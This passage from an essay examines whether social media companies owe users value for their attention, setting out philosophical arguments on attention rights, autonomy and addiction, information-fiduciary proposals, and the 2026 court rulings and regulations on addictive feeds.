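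Some critics of the attention economy don't think the debt is owed to individual users. Newman would let users bring class actions to recover many small losses at once, but opposes making private rights in attention the centre of reform, partly because attention markets affect communal values that individual claims tend to leave out. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, regard attention as a common good that companies over-exploit, and propose a Pigouvian tax, which would charge companies for the harm they do to others by capturing it. The tax could discourage a company from keeping Ana in the feed for those last forty minutes. But the money would go to the state, so if the company kept her there anyway, the tax would not address her complaint.

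## Arguments from autonomy, rights and exploitation

Payment can't account for everything companies owe their users, so philosophers have also appealed to people's rights over their own minds, respect for their ability to run their own lives, and the wrong of exploiting them. Most of these arguments rule out certain designs, but few of them alone oblige a company to make users' time worthwhile.

### A right to attention

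*The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention* (Fortney, 2025) discusses the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski's argument that a right to attention follows from the right people have over their bodies.

1. People have a right against serious interference with their bodies that they have not agreed to.
2. The reasons for that right are equally good reasons for a similar right over the mind.
3. Attention is central to how the mind works.
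4. Therefore people have a right against serious interference with their attention that they have not agreed to.

The second premise rests on consistency. If you have a right over your body because you own yourself, or because you need to control your own life, the same reasons seem to give you a right over your mind. Brainwashing takes away a person's control over their life much as physical force does. Fortney supports the third premise with a well-known experiment in which people watch a video and count the passes made by a team in white. Many fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit who walks across the screen and stops in the middle to beat their chest.

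Under Chomanski's right, people may direct their attention as they please, and others have a duty not to distract them against their will. An eye-catching headline is too small a distraction to count as a violation. Paramedics may ruin a quiet afternoon in the park because they have a good enough reason. People can also waive the right, as a basketball player does by taking free throws in front of a hostile crowd.

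A nightly notification that interrupts Ana while she is reading her novel could well violate this right if she never agreed to it. The feed is a harder case, because she opened it herself. Chomanski leaves open whether the industry routinely violates the right, because that depends on how serious the interference is and how far users consent to it.

Two earlier defenders of a right to attention were less cautious. Jasper Tran argued that people should have a legal right to be free from distraction because they can't avoid companies' demands for their attention. Anuj Puri defended a right to "attentional privacy", particularly against hypernudges and supernormal stimuli. Hypernudges are prompts that a company tailors to each person using large amounts of data. Supernormal stimuli exaggerate features that people evolved to notice, as sweets exaggerate sweetness. Puri treats exposure to them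 as close to coercion. That seems too strong, since people often close apps, and Chomanski found little evidence either way on how well hypernudges work.

Opening an app doesn't waive all of a user's rights. Fortney imagines a user who agrees to watch a few thirty-second advertisements every half hour. Showing these advertisements is no violation. But if the app also keeps showing the user outrageous material, and they brood on it and end up far more distracted than they had planned, Fortney counts this as a violation, because they didn't agree to that distraction. Regular users know roughly what they will get, however, so this argument works best for new users and for effects that people don't notice.

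Fortney also thinks that Chomanski's right assumes too much self-control. Buddhist texts describe the ordinary mind as "trembling" and "fickle", and someone whose attention drifts constantly gains little from being free to direct it. Fortney therefore adds a right to strengthen one's powers of attention. This right is partly negative, forbidding others to weaken those powers, and partly positive, entitling people to the support they need to train them. Buddhaghosa, who wrote a classic meditation manual, thought that such training required decent food and lodging, few chores, good friends and learned elders.

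Fortney compares this to the right to education, but a right to education doesn't oblige every company that sells to children to teach them to read. The positive part of the right seems to fall on society as a whole, and assigning a share of it to X would require a further argument. The manifesto *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending*, which also starts from Buddhist philosophy, likewise treats attention as part of a wider social and moral setting.

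A company is left with a duty not to distract users against their will or wear down their self-control. This duty is close to the no-harm duty, but not the same. A notification with wonderful news might violate Ana's right even though it leaves her better off. If she freely chose a dull feed, the company would respect her right while giving her nothing.

### The capacity to set ends

Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, start from Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. They understand humanity as the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals. They argue that smartphones can damage this capacity by weakening attention and self-control and instilling habits that conflict with what people are trying to do. Their book, *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (2024), quotes a woman who buys books and opens them,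 and then, she says, "I black out and I'm on Instagram".

They cite research in which interruptions delayed the completion of phone tasks by up to 400 per cent. People also made many more errors when they returned to a task if the interruption had lasted more than fifteen seconds. In one survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they used their phones more than they wanted to, as did 60 per cent of those aged 18 to 34.

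Aylsworth and Castro conclude that people have a duty to themselves to be digital minimalists, who may use technology a great deal but do so deliberately and in ways that fit their own goals. People also have a duty to promote these habits in others. Kant's own view poses a problem for this second duty, because he thought that people should promote one another's happiness but could not perfect one another, since each person has to set their own ends. Aylsworth and Castro answer that people can remove obstacles for others without choosing their ends for them, and can at the very least refrain from tempting them into compulsive habits.

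How much the duty to others demands depends on the relationship. Parents and teachers have a positive duty, because helping someone become independent is part of what they have taken on. It isn't your place to tell a stranger in a café how to live, even if their phone keeps interrupting them and they can't finish their work. Software developers have a negative duty. Aylsworth and Castro write that a developer who uses the psychology of addiction to maximize time in an app treats the user "more like Pavlov's dog than a rational agent".

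The developer's duty requires less than the parent's, but it is stricter. Parents can decide how and when to encourage their children's independence and do nothing wrong by missing an opportunity, whereas a developer does wrong every time they treat someone as a mere means.

Aylsworth and Castro think that users' enjoyment of an app doesn't make it acceptable if it leaves them less able to govern their own lives. This is their answer to developers who might say that people keep coming back because they enjoy the product. They accept that the same techniques can be harmless. A language app that nags its user about a winning streak, for example, may be helping them learn German, as they wanted.

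The evidence is a weaker part of the argument because most of it concerns phones and notifications, much of it is correlational, and very little isolates the effect of ranking. X might be able to change every weight in its ranking formula without changing how often Ana reaches for her phone. The argument therefore counts more clearly against features that encourage compulsive use than against any particular ranking objective.

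Kant also separated duties of virtue, which nobody can force a person to fulfil, from duties of right, which the state may enforce. If a friend insincerely promises to help you move house, she wrongs you, but the police shouldn't force her to help. If she steals your lamp, they can make her return it. For Kant, the state may use force only to protect freedom, which includes stopping people from obstructing the freedom of others. Aylsworth and Castro think that deliberately addictive design is such an obstruction and that laws against it can be legitimate, especially to protect children.

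The same theory limits what a law could demand. Kant called a government that imposes its own idea of happiness on its subjects "the greatest despotism thinkable". On his view, a legislature could forbid a company from damaging users' self-control but couldn't order it to make them happy. Kant's duty of beneficence requires everyone to help others with their goals but leaves people free to choose whom to help and when. The company's managers could fulfil it by volunteering at a hospital, so it gives Ana no claim to their help.

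### Attention as a moral skill

In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) are less concerned with how much self-control people have than with how well they use it. They think people can attend well or badly in what they attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. Suppose Ana's friend Beth is depressed after a divorce and posts about it. Ana might miss the posts, skim them, have to force herself to concentrate, or read every word because she finds the drama entertaining. In each case she falls short as a friend, even if Beth never finds out.

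People learn to direct their attention better through practice and through other people's reactions, such as being told as a child not to stare. Schuster and Lazar worry that a feed takes away this practice. Similarly, drivers who use only automatic cars tend to be bad at changing gear. People who supervise automated systems also tend to stop watching them, and drivers of partly self-driving cars have died as a result.

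Schuster and Lazar's more familiar complaint is that a feed built for engagement will rank celebrity clickbait above posts by Ana's friend Beth if Ana is more likely to tap on it. They also make a less familiar complaint, which applies even to a feed that always chooses well. If Ana reads about Beth only because the feed puts Beth's posts at the top, she will forget Beth when the feed stops doing so, whereas a good friend would notice that she hadn't heard from Beth and call her.

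This complicates the idea of ranking for the user's good. Beth's posts about a divorce may spoil Ana's evening, so a company that wanted to give Ana the most pleasant hour would hide them. If the company should serve Ana's considered desires instead, and she wants to be a good friend, it should show her the posts, though much of the benefit then goes to Beth. And if skill fades without practice, users could become worse at choosing for themselves as the company gets better at doing it for them. A best-interests duty would have to account for that loss, perhaps by leaving more choices to the user.

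Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is indirect and correlational. They say the big platforms have not let independent researchers run the necessary experiments, and they think it would be perverse to excuse the platforms because of an evidence gap that the platforms themselves maintain. That is a good argument for giving researchers access, but it doesn't show that the deskilling happens. Some lost skills also matter very little. Most people no longer remember their friends' telephone numbers, for example, and their friendships don't seem to have suffered.

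### What users want to want

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are about what to want, such as the same smoker's wish not to want it. Someone who follows the desires they endorse on reflection is, in one sense, being true to themselves.

Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping on another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or he may have found this one eye-catching but think such videos are a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or not watched it at all because his wife was talking to him. The recommender records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to send him more of the same. Brown concludes that feeds built on behavioural signals frustrate second-order desires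 by design, even if nobody at the company intends it.

Brown thinks that feeds can also do good. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations led her to a question that she could then answer for herself. But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown a lot of conservative religious content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts down contact with her relatives. He therefore wants feeds that users can control and that explain their suggestions.

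Each remedy has a drawback. Many users ignore the controls they already have, and a feed that showed House only what she had asked for might never have offered her the playlist. Brown suggests that a recommender could ask users about the patterns it finds. For example, it could tell them that they often engage with content popular among a certain group and ask whether they would like more of it.

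If benefiting people means satisfying their considered desires, Brown gives a strong reason to think that a company can't do it by watching what they do. But this argument is about how to benefit users, and it doesn't establish a duty to do so. A bookshop that stocks only thrillers frustrates a customer who wishes she read more history, but it wrongs nobody. Establishing a duty would require a reason why the company, unlike the bookshop, has to serve that wish.

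A more modest conclusion needs less support. Suppose a company asks Ana how long she wants to spend in the feed, and she says twenty minutes. If it then tries to keep her there for an hour, it is working against a wish it invited her to express. If it helped her stop on time, it would come close to meeting the no-loss duty without needing to know about the novel.

### Profiting from addiction

Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), argue that social media companies wrong people by addicting them. They adopt an account on which every addiction has six components: the activity dominates the person's life, it changes their mood, they need more and more of it for the same effect, they suffer when they can't have it, it brings them into conflict with themselves or others, and they relapse after trying to stop.

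They identify three common design features that encourage this. The first is the unpredictable reward that Eyal describes in *Hooked*, which users can get by pulling down the screen to refresh it. The second plays on people's desire for approval and their sense that they should return a favour. The third is the removal of natural stopping points, such as the bottom of a page.

Their argument adds three further claims:

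- Addiction does serious harm to people, and a company can't justify the harm by pointing to the benefits of social media, because people could have those benefits without addiction.
- The method is demeaning, because users supply the very data that the company uses to addict them. It is as if gamblers adjusted the slot machine against themselves each time they played.
- It is exploitative, because people have good reasons to be online. They can live perfectly well without casinos or cigarettes, but it is much harder to work, study and keep up with friends without the internet.

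Companies that live on advertising also have a strong incentive to go on doing it.

An obvious objection is that most users aren't addicts. Bhargava and Velasquez cite a pooled estimate that 6 per cent of the world's population is addicted to the internet. For social media in particular, studies using tested questionnaires found rates from 8.6 per cent among young Peruvians to 36.9 per cent among Indian students, but the questionnaires differed so much that Bhargava and Velasquez don't give a precise figure. At any of these rates, the argument doesn't cover someone like Ana, who scrolls for forty minutes too long and then goes to bed, though it may still cover the design she uses. A company that shows everyone the same addictive features exposes everyone to the risk of addiction, which on Milano and colleagues' view can wrong even those who don't become addicted.

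Bhargava and Velasquez's argument supports quite a demanding no-harm duty. It doesn't support a fair-return duty, because the wrong is the addiction, and an addicted user who received half of the advertising revenue would still be addicted. Exploitation can also mean taking far too much of the gain from a deal that benefits both sides. A boatman who agrees to save a drowning man in exchange for his house exploits him in this sense, even though the man is much better off for the deal. If social media companies do the same with people who can't easily stay offline, users might have a claim to a larger share even if nobody is addicted. Establishing that claim would require showing both that users have little real choice and that the present split is unfair.

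### Whether the psychology is too crude

All of these arguments assume some account of how the mind works, and a few of these accounts are too simple. Aylsworth and Castro repeat Eyal's claim that the promise of reward suppresses the parts of the brain associated with judgement. This suggests that people either choose to scroll or lose the ability to choose. Addiction researchers disagree about whether even drug addicts lose that ability. Bhargava and Velasquez note that some researchers think addicts keep choosing the drug because its benefits seem to them to outweigh its drawbacks.

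The usual contrast between attention that people direct and attention that something grabs has similar problems. What people notice also depends on their habits and on what has rewarded them in the past. Someone who picks up their phone at dinner without thinking may do so because of many earlier choices that seemed worthwhile at the time. Psychologists have also grown doubtful that self-control runs out with use.

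These points most weaken the claim that feeds coerce people. They barely affect the claim that attention given to a feed is unavailable for other things, because nobody disputes that a person can attend to only so much at once. Ana's hour is gone whether she spent it by choice, by habit or by something in between. The case against addictive design also survives in a more modest form, since a company that deliberately trains people into habits they regret wrongs them even if they could have resisted, though it is harder to say how seriously.

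*Attending Well in the Attention Economy* offers another way to rebuild the case, by claiming that the function of attention is to organize a person's mental resources to suit their needs in their situation. Someone could then criticize a feed for drawing Ana away from the sleep she needs, without diagnosing her with anything. They would still have to decide which needs count, since relief from a miserable day at work is arguably a need too.

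### Paternalism and responsibility

A duty to give people value seems to require someone to decide what is valuable for them. If a company hides celebrity gossip because it thinks its users should read about climate policy, it treats adults like children. This objection applies to the Kantian argument more than most, because that argument starts from respect for people's own ends. Aylsworth and Castro quote the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that choosing ends for another person is disrespectful. She thinks that helping someone choose well for themselves can be part of a parent's or teacher's job, but a social media company is neither.

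A company that asks people what they want from a feed, and ranks accordingly, is choosing the means to their ends, not the ends themselves. It has to choose means anyway, because some post must come first. The hard cases arise when people's instructions conflict with their behaviour. Suppose Ana asks for less gossip and then taps on every piece of gossip she sees. If the company follows her instruction, it overrides what she seems to want now in favour of what she said she wanted earlier. That looks acceptable as long as she can change the instruction easily. It would be paternalistic if the company had made up the instruction for her, or if she couldn't cancel it.

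The worry therefore applies most strongly to a best-interests duty based on a list of objective goods. It applies much less to a duty to follow users' own considered wishes, and hardly at all to a duty not to addict them.

Other critics say that adults are responsible for how they spend their time. Aylsworth and Castro largely agree, since they think people owe it to themselves to use their phones deliberately. But the user's responsibility doesn't in itself reduce the company's. A driver who speeds is at fault, and so is a manufacturer who knew that the car's brakes were bad. Users are also less responsible when a company has worked to weaken their self-control, and children are less responsible to begin with. As Browne and Watzl point out, a feed can also affect users' judgement of whether it is worthwhile.

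The critics have a better case against positive duties. If Ana knows what the app is like and is free to close it, it isn't clear why her disappointing evening should be the company's fault.

### Dependence on curation

Schuster and Lazar supply a premise that could fill this gap. They argue that there is so much information online that recommender systems are "not just useful but necessary for effective agency". They use this premise to explain why people's reliance on feeds is a moral concern, but it can also support a positive duty.

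1. Nobody can look through everything online that might matter to them, so people need something to select for them.
2. They can't check the selection, because they don't see what it left out.
3. The company invites them to rely on it.
4. Anyone who invites this kind of reliance ought to select with the other person's aims in view.

The first premise is truer for some users than for others. Someone looking for a job or a flat may have no practical way to search without a recommender, but someone who follows forty friends could read all their posts in chronological order and so needs a recommender much less. The second premise holds for almost everyone. The third depends on how the company presents its product. A company that labels its feed "For You" invites people to rely on it more than one that openly offers its app as a way to kill time.

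The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is plausible in ordinary cases. Readers of a travel guide can't inspect every hotel in Lisbon, so they depend on the writer's choice, and the writer owes them a competent and honest selection. If the writer ranks hotels, without saying so, by how much each one pays, readers can fairly complain that they didn't get what they were relying on. This duty doesn't stop the writer from earning a good living from the book, or require the writer to put readers' happiness before everything else.

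By analogy, a company that invites reliance would have to rank items for the purposes people rely on it for, and couldn't quietly replace those purposes with engagement. This is a positive duty, so avoiding harm wouldn't be enough to fulfil it. It is still weaker than a best-interests duty, which would need something more like the loyalty the law requires of lawyers and trustees.

It doesn't establish a no-loss duty either. Ana depends on the company to choose among posts, but she can choose between the posts and her novel herself, unless the company has designed the feed to make it harder to put the phone down.

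## What legal theory, courts and regulators require

A lawyer who urges a client to settle because the other side has paid for that advice breaks a legal duty, even if the settlement is fair. Lawyers, doctors and trustees are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act loyally for people who depend on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Google and Facebook owe their users duties of this kind. Among legal proposals, his and those based on it come closest to a duty to act in users' best interests. Courts and legislators have so far imposed much weaker duties, mostly to protect children.

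### Information fiduciaries

Balkin argues that platforms owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty because users are in a similar position to a lawyer's clients. Clients tell lawyers things that could ruin them, and they lack the expertise to judge the advice they get in return. Users depend on a platform and expose a great deal about themselves to it. They can't see what the company does with that information, and the company encourages them to trust it.

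Balkin was thinking mainly of personal data, but the idea extends naturally to ranking, because a company uses what it knows about people to decide what their feeds show them. If the company has learned from Ana's history that she finds it hardest to stop scrolling at eleven at night, and saves its most gripping posts for then, it is using her information against her.

Balkin would forbid platforms to win users' trust and then betray it, but they would owe users less than a doctor owes a patient. People don't expect a social network to look after their general welfare, and companies could still sell advertisements. In an article with Jonathan Zittrain, Balkin gave the example of a map app that takes a driver past a pancake restaurant on the way to the airport because the restaurant paid for the detour. A travel guide that secretly ranks hotels by what they pay wrongs its readers in the same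 way. Under this narrow duty, a company that filled Ana's last forty minutes with dull posts would not have been disloyal.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would require companies to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to them, and would forbid data processing and design that conflict with those interests. The duty would therefore apply to autoplay and ranking as well as the sale of data. A feed built to keep Ana for an hour would be hard to defend if the company knew that she usually regretted staying past twenty minutes.

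Even this duty mostly prohibits conduct, as duties of loyalty do elsewhere in the law. For example, a trustee may not buy the trust's house cheaply for themselves. The trustee's task, such as preserving a child's inheritance until she is 21, determines what they should achieve. A feed has no agreed task of that sort, so a judge could recognize some disloyal rankings without being able to say which ranking was best.

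US senators proposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality for online services in the Data Care Act of 2018, which did not pass. Under a code from Britain's data protection regulator, services that children are likely to use must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration in their design. This covers only children, and "a primary consideration" lets services weigh other considerations too.

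### Whether a company can serve users and shareholders

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Facebook was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to be loyal to the corporation and its shareholders. Facebook made its money from advertising and earned more when engagement rose, but some of what raises engagement is bad for users. Khan and Pozen argued that if the directors also owed loyalty to users, they would have to betray one group or the other.

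Ana's hour shows the conflict. She gains 3 units compared with reading her novel if the feed ends after twenty minutes, and nothing if it runs for the full hour. If the company earns 1 unit from the short feed and 2 from the long one, a director who thinks only of shareholders chooses the long feed, while a fiduciary for Ana chooses the short one.

Khan and Pozen think that comparing platforms to doctors hides a conflict of interest. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on harming patients, so they ask readers to imagine one who earned a living mainly by letting third parties market things to patients. Few people would expect such a doctor to stay loyal to patients. They argue that a duty of loyalty would change little unless it was strong enough to end the platforms' business model, in which case reformers should say so openly. They also fear that talk of loyalty would distract legislators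 from breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models directly.

Defenders reply that there is no legal conflict. Directors must obey the law even when breaking it would pay, so shareholders can't complain that a factory lost money by not dumping its waste in a river. A statutory duty to users would bind directors in the same way. Andrew Tuch argues in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that corporate law would then require the company to put users' interests ahead of its shareholders'. Banks and asset managers also have shareholders, and many already owe fiduciary duties to clients. Balkin adds that a fiduciary duty can work alongside antitrust law.

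The reply seems right about the law, but it leaves two practical difficulties. An asset manager's fee often rises when the client's savings grow, so their interests roughly align, but an advertising company's revenue isn't tied in this way to whether Ana was glad of her evening. A regulator would also have to detect disloyalty from outside the company. If X raised the weight on a reply from 5 to 6, the change might help people find conversations they value or might just start more quarrels, and no one could tell which from the number alone.

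### What has been imposed so far

The table sets out five measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Whom it protects | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Both companies have appealed | One plaintiff, and indirectly others with similar claims | No-harm |
| New Mexico order against Meta | Meta has said it will appeal | Mainly users under 18 in New Mexico | No-harm |
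| California's SB 976 | A federal judge has refused to block it, and the companies have gone to the appeals court | Users under 18 in California | No-harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | All users in the EU, with extra protection for minors | No-harm, plus openness about ranking |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Consumers in the EU | No-harm, with some weight given to lost time |

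None of the five obliges a company to benefit the people who use its feed, and none enforces a fair-return duty. The large payments in the American cases compensate for injury, punish deception or fund treatment, and nobody calculated them as the users' share of what companies earned from their attention.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there. Someone who fell ill after watching dieting videos therefore can't normally sue the platform as though it had made the videos. Lawyers for young users avoided this restriction by suing over the design of the apps. They mainly argued negligence, which makes a company liable if its failure to take reasonable care causes harm.

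A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury had also found against Meta (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. The damages were $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the trial judge refused to overturn the finding that the companies had harmed her by designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

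This is an ordinary legal form of the no-harm duty, which the companies owe to a particular person. Such a claim does not depend on whether millions of other teenagers enjoyed the same app. But the jury awarded money for a past injury and did not order any change to the feed. Any pressure to change it comes from the number of people who could sue, since a thousand awards of this size would cost $6 billion.

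Thousands of similar suits are in the federal courts. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them continue, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The ruling was narrow. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the judges lacked jurisdiction to hear the appeal at that stage because Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta can still raise the defence later.

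Later that month, Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026). The deal cut short a federal trial at which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement is far larger than the Los Angeles award, but it shows only what Meta would pay to avoid a verdict and leaves open what the law requires. Meta and Snap faced another jury in October (Euronews, *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*, 2026).

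### The New Mexico order

New Mexico's case shows in much more detail what a court will and won't do to a feed. In the first of its two parts, a jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 who had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it had they known. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. This enforces something like the car seller's duty to tell the truth, since the wrong was that people gave their attention on false terms.

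In the second part, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held that Meta had created a public nuisance (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as polluting a river. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the pollution but may not close the factory. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted the comparison and applied it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

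The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The judge allowed five years of the fifteen-year programme the state had asked for, and reduced the sum further because other platforms share the blame. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* likens the payment to paying for an environmental clean-up, though news reports called it a fine. The money goes to programmes that the state will run, much as the revenue from a pollution tax would. A teenager who lost sleep to Instagram for a year might get counselling from the fund but has no claim to a share of it.

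The evidence about the feed itself went well beyond the remedy. According to a 2023 Meta presentation, "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". An earlier presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, said that Meta could optimize for other things. It could pursue educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they truly value, and measure that value over the long run. The court agreed, finding that maximizing engagement is not the only way to build such a system.

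The judge then granted no relief on the ranking algorithms. The judge called the state's requests vague and aspirational, and thought that granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership to reduce its smoke. The requested orders would also directly change how the platforms display content, which would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The judge refused to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay for similar reasons, while agreeing that they made the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many people. Another reason for the refusal was that only Meta was before the court, and an order that changed its feed alone might have driven users to its rivals.

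The judge did restrict features that sit further from the content. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

- stop most push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and during school hours in term time;
- hide counts of likes unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total.

Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the limit would never affect someone with Ana's habits. It is aimed at extreme use. Meta's data showed that the heaviest one per cent of the state's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The cap also counts every hour the same, whether a teenager spends it on posts they regret or on talking to the only friends they have.

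The order also requires Meta to keep its data library open to researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, will decide which researchers and projects qualify. This partly addresses Schuster and Lazar's complaint that platforms maintain an evidence gap and benefit from it.

The limits may take years to have any effect. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and intends to appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

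### Disputed science

Three experts for Meta told the New Mexico court that studies don't definitively show that social media harms mental health. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed the evidence as a whole. One was Jean Twenge, the psychologist whose surveys Castro and Pham used when they argued against the attention market. Another, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media.

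Ward's figure is less certain than it sounds. Ward based it largely on a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other influences that the survey recorded and combining the results with published research. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. Factors that the survey didn't record could also explain part of the link. The judge remarked that Meta's three experts didn't regularly treat patients, but treating patients doesn't help much with this problem, because a psychiatrist sees the teenagers who are unwell and has no comparison group.

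Courts also use a different standard from scientists. A civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, and under New Mexico's rules a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is a significant link. That is reasonable for a court, which has to decide while researchers still disagree, but it means the verdicts are not scientific proof that feeds cause depression.

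The evidence is also limited on the question of ranking, because Ward estimated the effect of social media as a whole, including private messages, bullying by classmates and the sleep teenagers lose with a phone in bed. The estimate doesn't show how much harm would remain if Meta kept the app but changed the ranking objective. It therefore supports a fund for treatment better than it would have supported a new ranking formula.

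### SB 976 and the free-speech objection

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", defined as personalized streams built from a user's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the contested provisions turn personalization off by default for minors and limit their default feed to an hour a day. From 2027, companies must also assess whether a user is a minor.

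This is a no-harm duty in a precautionary form. The restriction applies without a family having to prove that a feed injured their child. The law still lets the company fill the remaining hour with any lawful content, even if it is worthless.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that the First Amendment protects their choices about what to show people as speech. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court in 2024 treated a platform's moderation of content as protected expression. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues. He agreed that banning posts about self-harm expresses a view, but held that personalizing a feed doesn't. He described a personalized feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform can show someone cat videos because a model predicts they will watch,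 without expressing any opinion about cats.

The judge refused a second request later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies turned to the Ninth Circuit in September. In October the state urged the court to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

A mirror is a poor description of a feed, because a feed's ranking also depends on weights the company chooses. Removing the "not interested" weight from X's formula moved a political quarrel above a friend's photograph, although nothing about the user had changed. But the ruling may still be right. A company can choose how much weight to give a reply without expressing a view about replies, just as a casino can set the odds on its slot machines without expressing a view. The Supreme Court had left room for this in *Moody* by declining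 to decide about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

More broadly, critics of the verdicts worry that juries are punishing editorial choices by treating them as design choices. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people celebrating the verdicts to consider what they are supporting. Newspaper editors also arrange their pages to hold readers, and few people would want a jury to award damages because a front page held readers' attention too well. Design is also hard to separate from content. Infinite scroll would keep nobody awake if every post showed a blank wall, so any harm must come from the two together.

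Judges have not agreed on how to separate a platform's design from its content. The Los Angeles case went to a jury on the basis that the two were separate. In New Mexico, the court found notifications far enough from content to regulate, but found infinite scroll and ranking too close to it. Judge Davila would let California regulate personalized ranking, at least for children.

The companies' two defences are hard to reconcile, because they present the feed as other people's speech under Section 230 and as their own under the First Amendment. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the New Mexico court cites, a ten-year-old died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had promoted to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that the promotion was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 didn't cover it. Under Davila's reasoning, ranking that merely reflects users' behaviour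 isn't TikTok's speech, but it looks more like the neutral handling of other people's posts, which could help TikTok under Section 230.

Under Davila's distinction, a feed is easier to regulate the less judgement the company exercises, which is awkward for anyone who wants the law to require that feeds benefit users. A company that demoted gossip because it thought its users deserved better would be making the kind of value judgement that the First Amendment protects, and a statute ordering it to demote gossip would replace the company's judgement with the government's. A law requiring companies to follow each user's own instructions would probably be easier to defend, because no official would be deciding what was worth reading.

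Balkin designed the fiduciary proposal partly with this problem in mind. A state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets without censoring public debate, because the rule comes from the relationship between lawyer and client. This reasoning works well for the sale of private data, but it less clearly applies to the order in which a company shows people public posts.

### European rules

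The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating ranking for adults. Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count for more than others. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Ana could switch to that version, but it might just show her recent or popular posts, and the Act doesn't guarantee that either version would be worth an hour of her time.

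The Act also places a more demanding obligation on the largest platforms. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists changes to the recommender among the possible steps. Independent auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to six per cent of its worldwide turnover. This is still a duty to avoid harm, but unlike the New Mexico order, it can apply to the recommender's objective.

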